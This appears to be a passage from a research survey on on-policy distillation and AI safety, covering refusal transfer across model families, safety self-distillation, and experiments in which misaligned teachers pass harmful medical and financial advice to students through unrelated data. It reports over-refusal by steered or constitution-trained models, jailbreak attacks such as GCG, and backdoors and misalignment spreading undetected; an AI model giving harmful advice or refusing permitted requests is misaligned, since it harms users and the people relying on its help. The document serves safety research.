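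Grading every token may be a mistake. In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 86 to 97% of student tokens matched a single teacher token across three pairs of models. Adding a loss for the remaining text lowered average accuracy in mathematics and programming by 0.27 to 1.20 points in all 18 settings they tried. *SimCT* (2026) had reported that students improve when training also compares short sequences of several tokens, but Hou and colleagues tested that method too and found it worse than using only the one-to-one matches. They tried only one kind of added loss, so a better one might still help.

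### The Llama students

The Llama students have about two and five times as many parameters as their teacher. Each cell shows the attack success rate, in percent, before and after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Student and training | HarmBench | TDC | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary safety training | 2.19 → 12.50 | 0 → 28.00 | 0 → 16.00 | 0 → 18.46 | 0.55 → 18.74 | 51.29 |
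| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled with ULD | 2.19 → 17.81 | 0 → 26.00 | 2.00 → 28.00 | 0 → 22.50 | 1.05 → 23.58 | 49.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled with GOLD | 2.81 → 8.12 | 0 → 12.00 | 4.00 → 15.00 | 0 → 11.15 | 1.70 → 11.57 | 51.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety training | 1.88 → 10.94 | 0 → 28.00 | 0 → 15.00 | 0 → 12.69 | 0.47 → 16.66 | 52.08 |
| Llama-3-8B, distilled with GOLD | 1.56 → 10.00 | 0 → 10.00 | 0 → 18.00 | 0.19 → 9.42 | 0.44 → 11.86 | 54.51 |

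GOLD helped both students, but less than same-family distillation had helped SmolLM2. After fine-tuning, SmolLM2 answered 65% fewer harmful requests with distillation than without it (35 instead of 99). The reduction was 37% for the 3B Llama (105 instead of 166) and 20% for the 8B Llama (104 instead of 130).

The 8B result is less reliable than its average suggests. TDC has only 50 requests but makes up a quarter of the average. The student's improvement on TDC, from 14 harmful answers to 5, accounts for 4.5 of the 4.8 points by which distillation beat ordinary safety training. The distilled student did slightly worse on JailbreakBench.

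The weaker transfer could be due to the students' size, their different family, or the change of loss, since the Llama students trained with GOLD's loss instead of reverse KL. Results from Hou and colleagues give some reason to suspect the loss. When they distilled mathematics and programming from a Qwen model into the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, GOLD raised the student's average score from 26.96% to only 27.16%, while reverse KL on the one-to-one matches raised it to 32.86%. Using reverse KL on those matches might also strengthen the transfer of refusal, but nobody seems to have tried it.

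The table also includes no off-policy students, and no students of a teacher with only ordinary safety training. It shows that refusal can transfer between model families, and presumably a harmful disposition could too, but it doesn't show that training on the student's own text caused the transfer. Shang and colleagues also chose the 0.7 weight based on the 3B student's safety and utility, which gives their method a small advantage over the baseline. Without the instruction data, this student's attack success rate rose by 13.49 points instead of 9.87, and its utility fell to 47.35%, so part of its durability came from ordinary training on fixed text.

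On-policy distillation can also remove refusals. In a Hugging Face experiment, a small Gemma 4 model initially refused to explain how to make a fire, while a larger Gemma 4 model gave a warning and then instructions. After 150 steps of distillation on survival questions, the small model gave detailed instructions. This was the intended result, but it is a single example, and Hugging Face did not report whether the small model also became more willing to answer dangerous questions.

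### Students with a different architecture

Shang and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images as well as text. The student wrote text-only replies, the same text-only teacher graded them, and the part of the student that processes images stayed fixed. After fine-tuning on science questions, the student complied with 8.82% of harmful requests about images, compared with 33.26% for a version with ordinary image-safety training. Refusal learned from text therefore carried over to images, although the distilled student had also trained on general image questions that the other version lacked, which may have contributed.

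A vision model like this still writes its text with a transformer, as the teacher does, but other experiments use students with different architectures. In a transformer, each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, so memory use grows with the text. State-space models and other forms of linear attention compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, and hybrids combine the two designs.

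In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) turned transformers into hybrids by replacing 27 of their 36 attention layers. The original model then served as the teacher and the hybrid as the student. An error in the student's text also corrupts its summary of that text, so errors should accumulate faster than usual. The table compares ways of continuing to train a converted Qwen3-4B on 400 million tokens.

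| Source of the training text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 87.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Teacher | 80.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Existing documents | 78.1% | 17.1% | 15.8% |

This is one of the largest advantages on-policy training has shown in any direct comparison. It fits the theory that the student's own text matters most when the student can't copy its teacher exactly. But the off-policy students appear to have used forward KL and the on-policy student reverse KL, so this comparison has the same flaw as the refusal comparison. The method also worked when the replacement layers were Mamba-3, a state-space design.

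Raje and colleagues measured reasoning, retrieval and common sense, but not dispositions. This omission matters because *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), which converts transformers by off-policy distillation, warns that conversion may weaken instruction following and alignment. It attributes this shortcoming to all existing methods for distilling a transformer into a hybrid. The original model would be a natural teacher for restoring those behaviours, much as it was for the company assistant.

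Diffusion language models differ even more, because they start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Their half-finished text is usually not a prefix that an ordinary teacher can continue. In *JustOPD*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had the diffusion model Dream-7B write from left to right during training so that Qwen3-14B could grade it. With a limit of 256 tokens, the teacher at first did worse than its student, so the researchers trained it to give shorter answers. Training the student with reverse KL under the same limit then raised its score from 77.0% to 81.0% on school arithmetic and from 31.8% to 38.8% on harder mathematics. The student kept these gains when it went back to filling in blanks in any order. The researchers tested only mathematics.

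*Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (Su, Helwig and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the student on the partly filled texts it produces in normal use. The teacher was a transformer, and the student was the same transformer converted into a diffusion model. For each blank, the teacher gave its probabilities based on the finished text to the left. The student kept abilities that this training had not targeted, such as writing in several languages, which is encouraging but isn't evidence about refusal.

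Refusal could be harder to transfer to a diffusion model. A left-to-right transformer that opens with "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse, but a diffusion model might fill in part of a scam email before it writes the opening words. Training only on left-to-right text, as Zhang and colleagues did, would give the diffusion model no practice in recovering from that mistake.

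## A model taught by itself under safety instructions

If a developer has neither a safety-pretrained teacher nor an earlier version of the model that still behaves well, they can use the model itself as the teacher. Most models behave more safely with a safety policy in their prompt. In self-distillation, the student writes its replies without the policy, and the same model grades them with the policy in its prompt. If this works, the student keeps the safer behaviour when the developer leaves the policy out.

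### The same model with more in its prompt

The usual loss is reverse KL along the student's text. With S for the student's next-token distribution and T for the teacher's:

loss = average over the student's trajectories of Σ KL( S given request and text so far ‖ T given **policy**, request and text so far )

The two models start with the same parameters, so any initial gap between them comes from the policy. Each update changes only the student. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* explains that if the updates also changed the teacher, the teacher could close the gap by learning to ignore its extra information.

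One training step in *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) works like this:

1. The student answers a batch of 128 harmful requests without seeing the policy, in at most 512 tokens each.
2. The teacher reads the policy, the request and the student's answer, and returns its probabilities at every position.
3. The algorithm computes the reverse KL over the student's 256 most likely tokens and updates the student.
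4. The teacher's parameters move 1% of the way towards the student's.

Suppose a user asks for a scam email and the student starts its reply with "Sure", a word it gave probability 0.8. The teacher is the same model with the safety policy in its prompt, and it gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.05. Training therefore makes the student less likely to start with "Sure", even without the policy in its prompt.

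Three groups introduced the approach in early 2026, mainly to teach skills. Shenfeld and colleagues developed SDFT, which puts a worked answer in the teacher's prompt. It taught new facts better than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter and colleagues, used error messages from failed programs. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning. Siyan Zhao and colleagues used worked solutions to teach reasoning. When *EOPSA* applied Zhao's method to Qwen3-1.7B with a safety prompt, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 16.5%.

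### Why it fails differently in safety

Self-distillation can harm a student model trained on mathematics. The teacher has the answer in its prompt, so the student may learn to write briefly and confidently, as if it knew the answer, without learning the reasoning. Some students even refer to a reference solution that they can't see. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) thought safety training might avoid these problems, because a constitution (a set of written principles) contains no answer to copy.

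One experiment applied this method to Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes images and text. Other models then compared its replies with those it gave before training. An unchanged model would win 50% of comparisons. The trained model won 64.5% on safety but 25.0% on helpfulness. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and condemned them, while the trained model declined to help and only condemned the methods.

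The constitution had made the teacher's replies shorter, less varied and more like refusals, and reverse KL pushed the student further in that direction. The student's replies shared few words with the constitution, so it wasn't copying the text. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain, as Jin and colleagues do in mathematics, brought helpfulness back to 45.9%, but safety fell to 50.8%, about where it started.

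Wen and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified geometric model. A worked answer is a target, and training pulls the student towards it. A constitution marks out an unsafe region, and training pushes the student away from it without specifying where to go. They represent safety and expressiveness (roughly length, variety and detail) as two directions with a correlation ρ between them. The side effect on expressiveness is then about:

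change in expressiveness = ρ/(1 − ρ²) · (push away from the unsafe region)

With ρ = 0 there is no side effect, but with ρ = −0.5 a push of 1 lowers expressiveness by 0.67. The negative ρ is an assumption, so the model shows how safety pressure could shorten replies but doesn't prove that it did.

This kind of damage is easy to miss, because a model can keep answering harmless requests while giving much worse answers. On another test, VLGuard, the same student's "safe compliance" score rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.6%.

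### Training the teacher first

The remedy has two stages. In the first, Wen and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt, using 5,000 texts from two sources. For ordinary requests, the copy learns to reproduce the original model's replies, so it keeps its usual style when the constitution is present. For safety requests, stronger models write replies under the constitution, other models filter them, and the original model rewrites them. The researchers then select rewritten replies to match the original model's usual reply lengths.

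In the second stage, this copy becomes the teacher and grades the student's text with the constitution in its prompt. The student therefore learns partly, though indirectly, from stronger models, so this is not pure self-distillation.

The first two columns of results give the share of comparisons won against the original model on BeaverTails-V, a set of safety-related requests with images. MathVista tests mathematics with images.

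| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Safety | Helpfulness | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| SFT, no constitution | 59.6% | 56.5% | 69.4% |
| On-policy distillation from that SFT model | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Two-stage method | 77.8% | 81.3% | 72.7% |
| Two-stage method with an added reward | 84.2% | 75.3% | 72.5% |

The student in the third row also wrote its own training text, but its teacher had no constitution, and the student ended up only slightly safer than the teacher. Most of the further gain in the fifth row therefore probably came from the constitution in the teacher's prompt rather than from training on the student's own text.

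The remedy also reduced safety somewhat. On VLGuard, the student taught by the untrained teacher scored 91.7% for safety, and the two-stage student scored 81.1%. Reinforcement learning reached 95.1%, but its safe compliance fell to 51.8%.

The results are sensitive to how the first stage is done. Training the teacher for five passes over its texts instead of two lowered the student's safety score from 77.8% to 55.7%. Leaving out the original model's own replies hardly affected safety but lowered the MathVista score to 64.6%.

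### A written policy, a steered network and a token filter

Wu and colleagues start from a written policy, such as one adapted from guidance on AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. A stronger model writes requests that violate the policy, and a filter keeps those on which the policy changes the student's behaviour most. The filter compares the probability the student assigns to its own reply with the probability it assigns to the reply it would give under the policy. If the average log probability per token is −0.5 for its own reply and −2.5 for the other, the request scores 2.0 and probably stays. If the figures are −0.5 and −0.7, it scores only 0.2.

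For Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered the average attack success rate on four tests from 31.5% to 7.0%. The filter contributed a lot, since the rate on one set of jailbreaks was 12.4% with filtered requests and 25.9% with randomly chosen ones. The student answered 88.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, down from 94.4%. After SFT on safe replies, it answered 81.6%, but a different model wrote those replies, so SFT may have done worse for a reason other than its off-policy text.

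In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) create the teacher by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. They find a direction associated with refusal by comparing activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests. They then add that direction at one layer, at every token, which produces a teacher that refuses almost everything. A Llama model steered this way declined to say who Larry Page is and brought up hacking and fraud.

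The loss covers only 50 "safety tokens". To choose them, Li and colleagues have the steered teacher refuse harmless requests and examine the first five or seven tokens of each refusal. At each position, they list the 200 tokens whose probability steering raised most, then keep the 50 tokens that appear on the most lists. These include "Sorry" and words such as "illegal". The student then trains on its own replies to just 100 harmful requests.

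*EOPSA* deals with how the teacher's guidance weakens in long replies. Its researchers cut off the student's replies to harmful requests at various lengths and had the teacher finish them. The share that ended safely, the "teacher rescue rate", fell steeply as the student's part got longer. Training therefore uses the longest of three limits (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of replies. The limit started at 128 and rose to 1,024 after 50 steps, as the student's openings became safer.

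A second filter keeps only positions where the two models' most likely tokens suggest a safety decision. For example, it keeps a position where the student would continue with "Then" and the teacher with "But". It drops differences in style, which account for most of the gap between the models. About seven tokens per reply remain, compared with 654 in ordinary self-distillation.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning average |
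|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 16.5% | 6.8% | 60.5% |
| With the length limit | 13.9% | 6.8% | 60.5% |
| With the token filter | 10.8% | 7.4% | 61.2% |
| With both | 8.9% | 6.2% | 61.7% |

The token filter improved safety more than the length limit did. Late collapse does happen, but it reduced safety only modestly here. Without the token filter, attack success was 14.9% with a fixed limit of 512 tokens and 17.2% with 1,024.

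*EOPSA* also reports attacks on a 4-billion-parameter student, using 100 harmful requests. Two attacks that repeatedly reword a request succeeded 28% and 26% of the time before training and never afterwards. The success rate of a third, GCG, fell only from 21% to 17%. GCG searches for text that makes the model skip its reasoning and begin by complying. This student normally reasons before it answers, so it had probably had little practice with replies that begin this way.

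### Why the student did not learn to refuse everything

*SafeSteer* is the clearest case of a student learning a desired tendency without taking it as far as the teacher does. The harmless requests in this table are 805 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Attack success: before, student, teacher | Harmless requests refused: before, student, teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9%, 0.9%, 0.1% | 2.2%, 4.0%, 98.4% |
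| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6%, 1.5%, 0% | 1.4%, 2.7%, 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3%, 4.1%, 0% | 2.1%, 2.2%, 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8%, 3.5%, 0% | 1.6%, 1.2%, 100% |

The Llama students didn't learn to over-refuse, but this is weak evidence because they learned little from their teachers. The Qwen students provide stronger evidence. Attack success fell by about two thirds in both, while the number of harmless instructions they refused rose from 18 to 32 in one and from 11 to 22 in the other. But the harmless instructions were requests like how to clean a showerhead, and over-refusal usually shows up on requests that sound dangerous.

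Li and colleagues think that training only on safety tokens protected the student's other abilities. When they trained on the whole vocabulary instead, Qwen2.5-7B's average on mathematics and programming fell from 53.8% to 52.9%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 44.9% to 41.1%. They did not report how often these students refused harmless requests, but a student that had picked up the teacher's habit of refusing would presumably refuse most mathematics problems and score close to zero. So token selection seems to prevent some damage, but it can't be the main reason the student remained willing to answer. This is consistent with the *EOPSA* results, where adding the token filter alone slightly increased over-refusal.

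Training on the student's own text could be the reason, but *SafeSteer* doesn't compare its student with one trained on replies the steered teacher wrote. The nearest comparison is in *EOPSA*, which tested ThinkSafe, an offline method that trains a model on safe replies it generated beforehand. Across three models, ordinary on-policy self-distillation gave attack success rates 1 to 5 points lower than ThinkSafe, but refusal rates on harmless requests 1 to 4 points higher. This suggests that a student can avoid over-refusal without training on-policy, though the comparison is inconclusive because the two methods used different data and training recipes.

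A simpler explanation is that the student trained only on 100 harmful requests, which it was right to refuse, while the steered teacher's excess refusals appear on harmless ones. The original model could already tell most harmful requests from harmless ones, so training could strengthen refusal where the model already tended to refuse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model that can already refuse. An explanation based on the choice of prompts would also fit the failure that Wen and colleagues found, where the student became unhelpful on the same kind of requests it had trained on.

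Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would have the steered teacher grade replies to harmless requests as well. The second would train another student on the teacher's written refusals of the same 100 harmful requests. If that student also kept answering harmless requests, on-policy training would not explain why the transfer was selective.

### Can the student do better than a prompt?

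A student that matched its teacher perfectly would behave like the original model with the policy in its prompt. The only benefit of self-distillation might therefore seem to be that the prompt no longer needs to include the policy.

Some of the *SafeSteer* results support this objection. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained models a two-sentence safety instruction, attack success fell to 0.7% for Qwen3-4B, 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.7% for Llama-3-8B, all below the trained students' rates. Only Qwen2.5-7B did better with training, at 1.5% compared with 4.5% under the instruction. Steering produces a safer teacher than prompting does, but the student acquired only part of that safety.

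*PolicyAlign* gives the opposite result. In this table, the prompted models are the original models with the full policy in their prompt, and the trained students run without it.

| Model | Attack success: prompted, trained | XSTest requests answered: prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2%, 4.7% | 68.8%, 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3%, 7.0% | 85.2%, 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.5%, 3.0% | 82.4%, 90.4% |
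| Qwen3-4B | 11.4%, 5.6% | 71.2%, 87.6% |

All four students were safer than the prompted model and less prone to over-refusal. One likely reason is that the teacher in *PolicyAlign* is slowly updated to match the student. As the student becomes safer, so does the teacher, which still has the policy in its prompt, so the student can improve beyond the original prompted model. *EOPSA* tested a cruder version, copying the student's parameters into the teacher every 100 steps. Attack success fell from 16.5% to 8.4%, but the reasoning average dropped from 60.5% to 55.4%.

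A moving teacher isn't always necessary. With a fixed teacher and both filters, the safety gain of the *EOPSA* students was 137% of the teacher's for Qwen3-1.7B and 103% for Qwen3-4B. The researchers attribute this to the student learning the teacher's turns towards refusal but not its hesitations. Wen and colleagues also report a student that beat its teacher, but they tested the teacher without the constitution in its prompt, so their result doesn't resolve the objection.

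The teacher's prompt can also contain information that no deployed assistant would have. *EOPSA* uses a teacher prompt stating that the request is harmful and that the model must refuse. A developer can't put that in an assistant's standing instructions, because most requests are harmless. The student isn't given this information, so unlike the teacher, it has to learn to recognise harmful requests.

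## A misaligned teacher compared across three training methods

A safety teacher chosen for its good behaviour may also have a harmful disposition that nobody has noticed, and a student might pick it up even when it writes its own training text. Askin and colleagues tested this by misaligning several teachers and distilling each one in three ways on harmless prompts.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

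The experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists. Its preference for owls rose substantially, although the data never mentioned an animal.

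Misalignment spread in the same way. A teacher trained to write insecure code wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked aligned. A student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers themselves could reliably detect the trait in the data.

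The effect usually did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. This fits Cloud and colleagues' proof that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher did, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

To see why, imagine a model with two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls is a, and its output on number prompts is 2a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which raises its number output to 0.2. A student that starts from the same zeros is trained to match only the number output. That output is twice as sensitive to a as to b, so training changes a twice as much and ends at a = 0.08 and b = 0.04. The student now has 80% of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were a different model, with a number output of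 b − 2a, training it to match the same 0.2 would end at a = −0.08, and it would like owls less than before.

The theorem allows any inputs, including text the student wrote, so it gives no reason to expect that on-policy training would block the effect. But *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only one step from the shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific explanation: the trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's activations, and the student learns to add the same direction to its own. Removing that direction from the teacher largely prevented the transfer.

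When the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers cautioned that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, according to a summary by Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since reported that learned skills can also pass through unrelated data, as can backdoors, which change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears.

### How the researchers misaligned the teachers

Askin and colleagues made their teachers using emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may start to endorse extremist politics or rule by AI.

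The prompts form a grid of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each of the 12 combinations, or cells, has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. In one medical advice prompt, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether to stop taking it. The harmful reply tells the user to stop, while the safe one recommends seeing a doctor and reducing the dose slowly. Harmful summaries leave out the warnings in the original passage.

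The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning a model on the harmful replies from one cell, then tested it on all 12 cells. A judge model applied the alignment and coherence thresholds described earlier, and it agreed with a human on 88 to 96% of answers, depending on the task. The total used to calculate the misalignment rate excludes refusals. If a model refuses 20 of 100 requests and gives 40 misaligned answers, its rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, so a student that starts refusing more often doesn't necessarily get a lower rate.

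Misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. How often teachers gave misaligned answers also depended on which task they had learned to do badly. Averaged over all 12 cells, Llama teachers trained on harmful tutoring gave misaligned answers 69.4% of the time, compared with 22.7% for those trained on harmful summaries. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a fluent but harmful answer, produced more misalignment than tightly constrained ones.

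The researchers also studied the spread in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, neither of them harmful, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one "misaligned". Retraining the model to give that answer in one domain changed its answers in other domains more when it had learned the task well. For the hardest task, the spread roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, when the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%.

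### Three students with the same training budget

Each student began as the aligned model from which its teacher had been made. The training prompts were 240 ordinary requests on 29 topics, from cooking to law. The three methods differed as follows:

| Method | Who writes the replies | What the teacher reveals at each position |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | The token it wrote |
| Off-policy matching | Teacher | Its probability for every possible token |
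| On-policy distillation | Student | Its probability for the token the student wrote |

For the two off-policy methods, the teacher answered each prompt five times, and a judge model removed replies that scored below 60 for alignment or coherence. This filter is stricter than the test, where an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30. The on-policy student wrote as many replies to each prompt as had survived the filter. All three methods used the same batch size and number of updates, with three passes over the prompts. The researchers tried six learning rates for each method and reported the best run from each.

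The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers across all 12 test cells, averaged over the 12 teachers.

| Model | Teacher | SFT | On-policy | Off-policy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

Training on its own text did not protect the student from the teacher's misalignment. On-policy distillation passed on 10 to 12 percentage points more misalignment than SFT in all three models, and about as much as off-policy matching. The small differences between these last two methods mean little, since their order reversed in a separate set of Llama results, which should describe the same kind of run. There, on-policy distillation reached 42.2% and off-policy matching 43.5%.

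On-policy distillation also learned more slowly in those results. It was only 2.9 points ahead of SFT after one pass over the prompts and 8.7 points ahead after three. SFT improved little after the second pass, perhaps because it reused the same replies while the on-policy student could write new ones.

### Ordinary requests and mathematics problems

The researchers then replaced the ordinary requests with 7,500 mathematics problems. They used four Llama teachers, each trained on one combination of task (advice or critique) and subject (medicine or sport), and tested the students only on those four combinations. The rates are higher than in the previous table because advice and critique spread more misalignment than summarization. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

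| Method | Trained on ordinary requests | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy matching | 71.5% | 31.8% |

When the training prompts were ordinary requests, on-policy distillation closed 79% of the gap between the original model and the teachers, and SFT closed 66%. With mathematics prompts, on-policy distillation closed 23% and SFT closed 25%, so the on-policy advantage disappeared. Even so, a student trained only on mathematics under a misaligned teacher gave harmful advice more than three times as often as before.

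Training on mathematics passed on less misalignment, even though it used over six times as many replies and about twice as many updates. Askin and colleagues suggest that a mathematics solution gives the teacher few chances to show its misalignment. If the teacher and student would write nearly the same next step, the token scores are close to zero and the student learns little from on-policy distillation. The number of passes may also matter, since the students went through the mathematics problems only once and the on-policy advantage on ordinary requests had grown with each pass.

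The paper also reports a smaller run of off-policy matching on mathematics, with 2,000 problems instead of 7,500, which gave 28.0% instead of 31.8%. Results for three of the four teachers changed little. Most of the gap comes from the teacher trained on harmful sports advice, whose students gave misaligned answers 38.8% of the time in the larger run and 26.8% in the smaller one. One unusual run could therefore explain much of off-policy matching's apparent lead on mathematics.

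### Removing the student's harmful replies

On-policy distillation might spread misalignment by amplifying bad replies that the student already writes occasionally. To test this, the researchers had a judge model score every reply for alignment and coherence before training, and discarded any that scored 60 or lower on either. This filter removed 15 to 20% of the replies.

The filter made almost no difference to how often the students gave misaligned answers. After three passes, the rates with the filter were 39.6% for Llama, 37.6% for Qwen and 33.8% for OLMo. Without it, they were 39.3%, 36.8% and 34.4%.

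The token score may explain this. Suppose a user asks about stopping a medicine and the student starts to recommend seeing a doctor. The student gives the first word of that recommendation a probability of 0.7, and the misaligned teacher gives it 0.4. The score is ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56, so training makes the cautious reply less likely. The filter keeps the reply because it is safe, so the penalty for caution stays in the training data.

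In SFT, the student learns to copy the teacher's replies. The same filter therefore works against the transfer of misalignment, because it discards the harmful replies, which are the most direct evidence of how the teacher behaves. This may partly explain why SFT transferred less misalignment, but the researchers did not report how much SFT transfers without the filter.

This result also complicates an earlier prediction that reverse KL should strengthen a tendency the student already has but struggle to install one it almost never shows. The original Llama model rarely gave misaligned answers, yet training changed it a great deal. Perhaps harmful advice didn't require any token the student almost never wrote. For example, a reply that leaves out "ask your doctor first" uses ordinary words, so the student only has to become less likely to add the warning.

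### The teacher sets the direction and the data the amount

With off-policy matching, one model can write the text while another supplies the target probabilities. Askin and colleagues used this to separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the text. They tried all four combinations of teacher and writer with two misaligned Qwen3-14B models, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. The last four columns give the student's misalignment rate on four test cells.

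| Teacher | Writer | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

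Changing the writer altered each rate by at most five points, while changing the teacher altered some by more than 50. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines where the student becomes misaligned, and that the data control how much of the misalignment the student picks up.

Text from another model family worked almost as well. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, students reached 62.4% on Qwen's text, 59.9% on OLMo's and 58.9% on Llama's. Even reference solutions to mathematics problems, which the teacher did not write, raised the Llama student's rate to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% for the teacher's own solutions.

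How much of the teacher's misalignment reaches the student seems to depend much more on the prompts than on who writes the replies. Switching from ordinary requests to mathematics lowered the rate by about 40 points, while switching writers usually changed it by only a few. Both comparisons used off-policy matching, so they don't show whether the writer matters more when the student keeps writing new text as it learns.

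### Repairing a misaligned student

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, with a misaligned model as the student and the original aligned model as the teacher. Using the same ordinary requests, all three methods brought the student back to about the original model's level of alignment. With off-policy matching, for example, Llama's misalignment rate on medical and financial questions fell from 75.3% to 0.4%. A good disposition therefore transferred more completely than a bad one had. The researchers suggest this is because the models had extensive safety training before the narrow training that misaligned them.

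The student in this test had recently been the same model as its teacher, as with Thinking Machines' company assistant. But here SFT also restored the behaviour almost completely, which left little room for on-policy training to do better. In separate experiments, fine-tuning on safe replies from almost any one cell also brought misalignment close to zero. This kind of damage may be too easy to repair for the test to show a difference between the methods.

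A harder version used 800 of the harmful examples that had originally misaligned the student, with the aligned teacher supplying its probabilities at every position. Llama's rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3%, and Qwen's from 70.1% to 0.4%. Text that makes a model harmful when it learns to copy the tokens can therefore make it safe when it learns to match an aligned teacher's probabilities instead.

In this experiment, the aligned teacher's probabilities were still useful inside harmful replies, which bears on the worry that a teacher's guidance becomes useless once a reply has gone wrong. However, the replies were short answers to single questions, and the teacher had the same origin as the student.

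### What the comparison isolates

On-policy distillation and SFT differ both in whose text the student trains on and in what the training signal reveals about the teacher. On-policy scores can show that the teacher is less cautious than the student even when every word is harmless. The student's training on its own text may therefore not be the only reason on-policy distillation beat SFT.

Comparing SFT with off-policy matching isolates that second difference, because both used the same filtered replies. Revealing the teacher's full distribution raised misalignment by 10.1 points for Llama, 12.6 for Qwen and 9.7 for OLMo. On-policy distillation produced more misalignment than SFT by almost the same amounts: 11.4, 11.8 and 10.2 points. Access to the full distribution could therefore explain the whole gap between on-policy distillation and SFT.

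Another test in the paper changed only the source of the text. The aligned student wrote its replies once, before training, and the researchers then trained it to match the misaligned teacher's full distribution on that fixed text. About as much misalignment transferred as with teacher-written text. For teachers misaligned on summarization, the Llama student reached 19.8% with its own text and 18.6% with the teacher's, and the Qwen student reached 20.6% and 20.5%. Those teachers passed on the least misalignment, so any difference would be hard to see in these figures.

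This suggests that it mattered little whether the student wrote the text, but the text was fixed, whereas in standard on-policy distillation the student writes new text throughout training. Fixed text often did better in mathematics, where Zhao and colleagues observed that it exposes the student to more tokens the teacher prefers. Nobody has reported a misalignment experiment that matches the teacher's full distribution on fresh student text.

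DAgger's logic also predicts little benefit from on-policy training in this experiment. The teacher and student began as the same model and wrote replies of at most 256 tokens to everyday questions, so they probably reached many of the same prefixes.

The timing of the test may also matter. In the refusal experiments of Shang and colleagues, the on-policy advantage appeared only after further fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues measured misalignment straight after distillation, so they could have missed a difference in how long the misalignment lasts.

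### Passing on a liking for bears

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested on-policy distillation on a simpler trait. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing that people love bears more than any other animal. The student was a fresh copy of the original model. It continued short passages of ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's full distribution with reverse KL.

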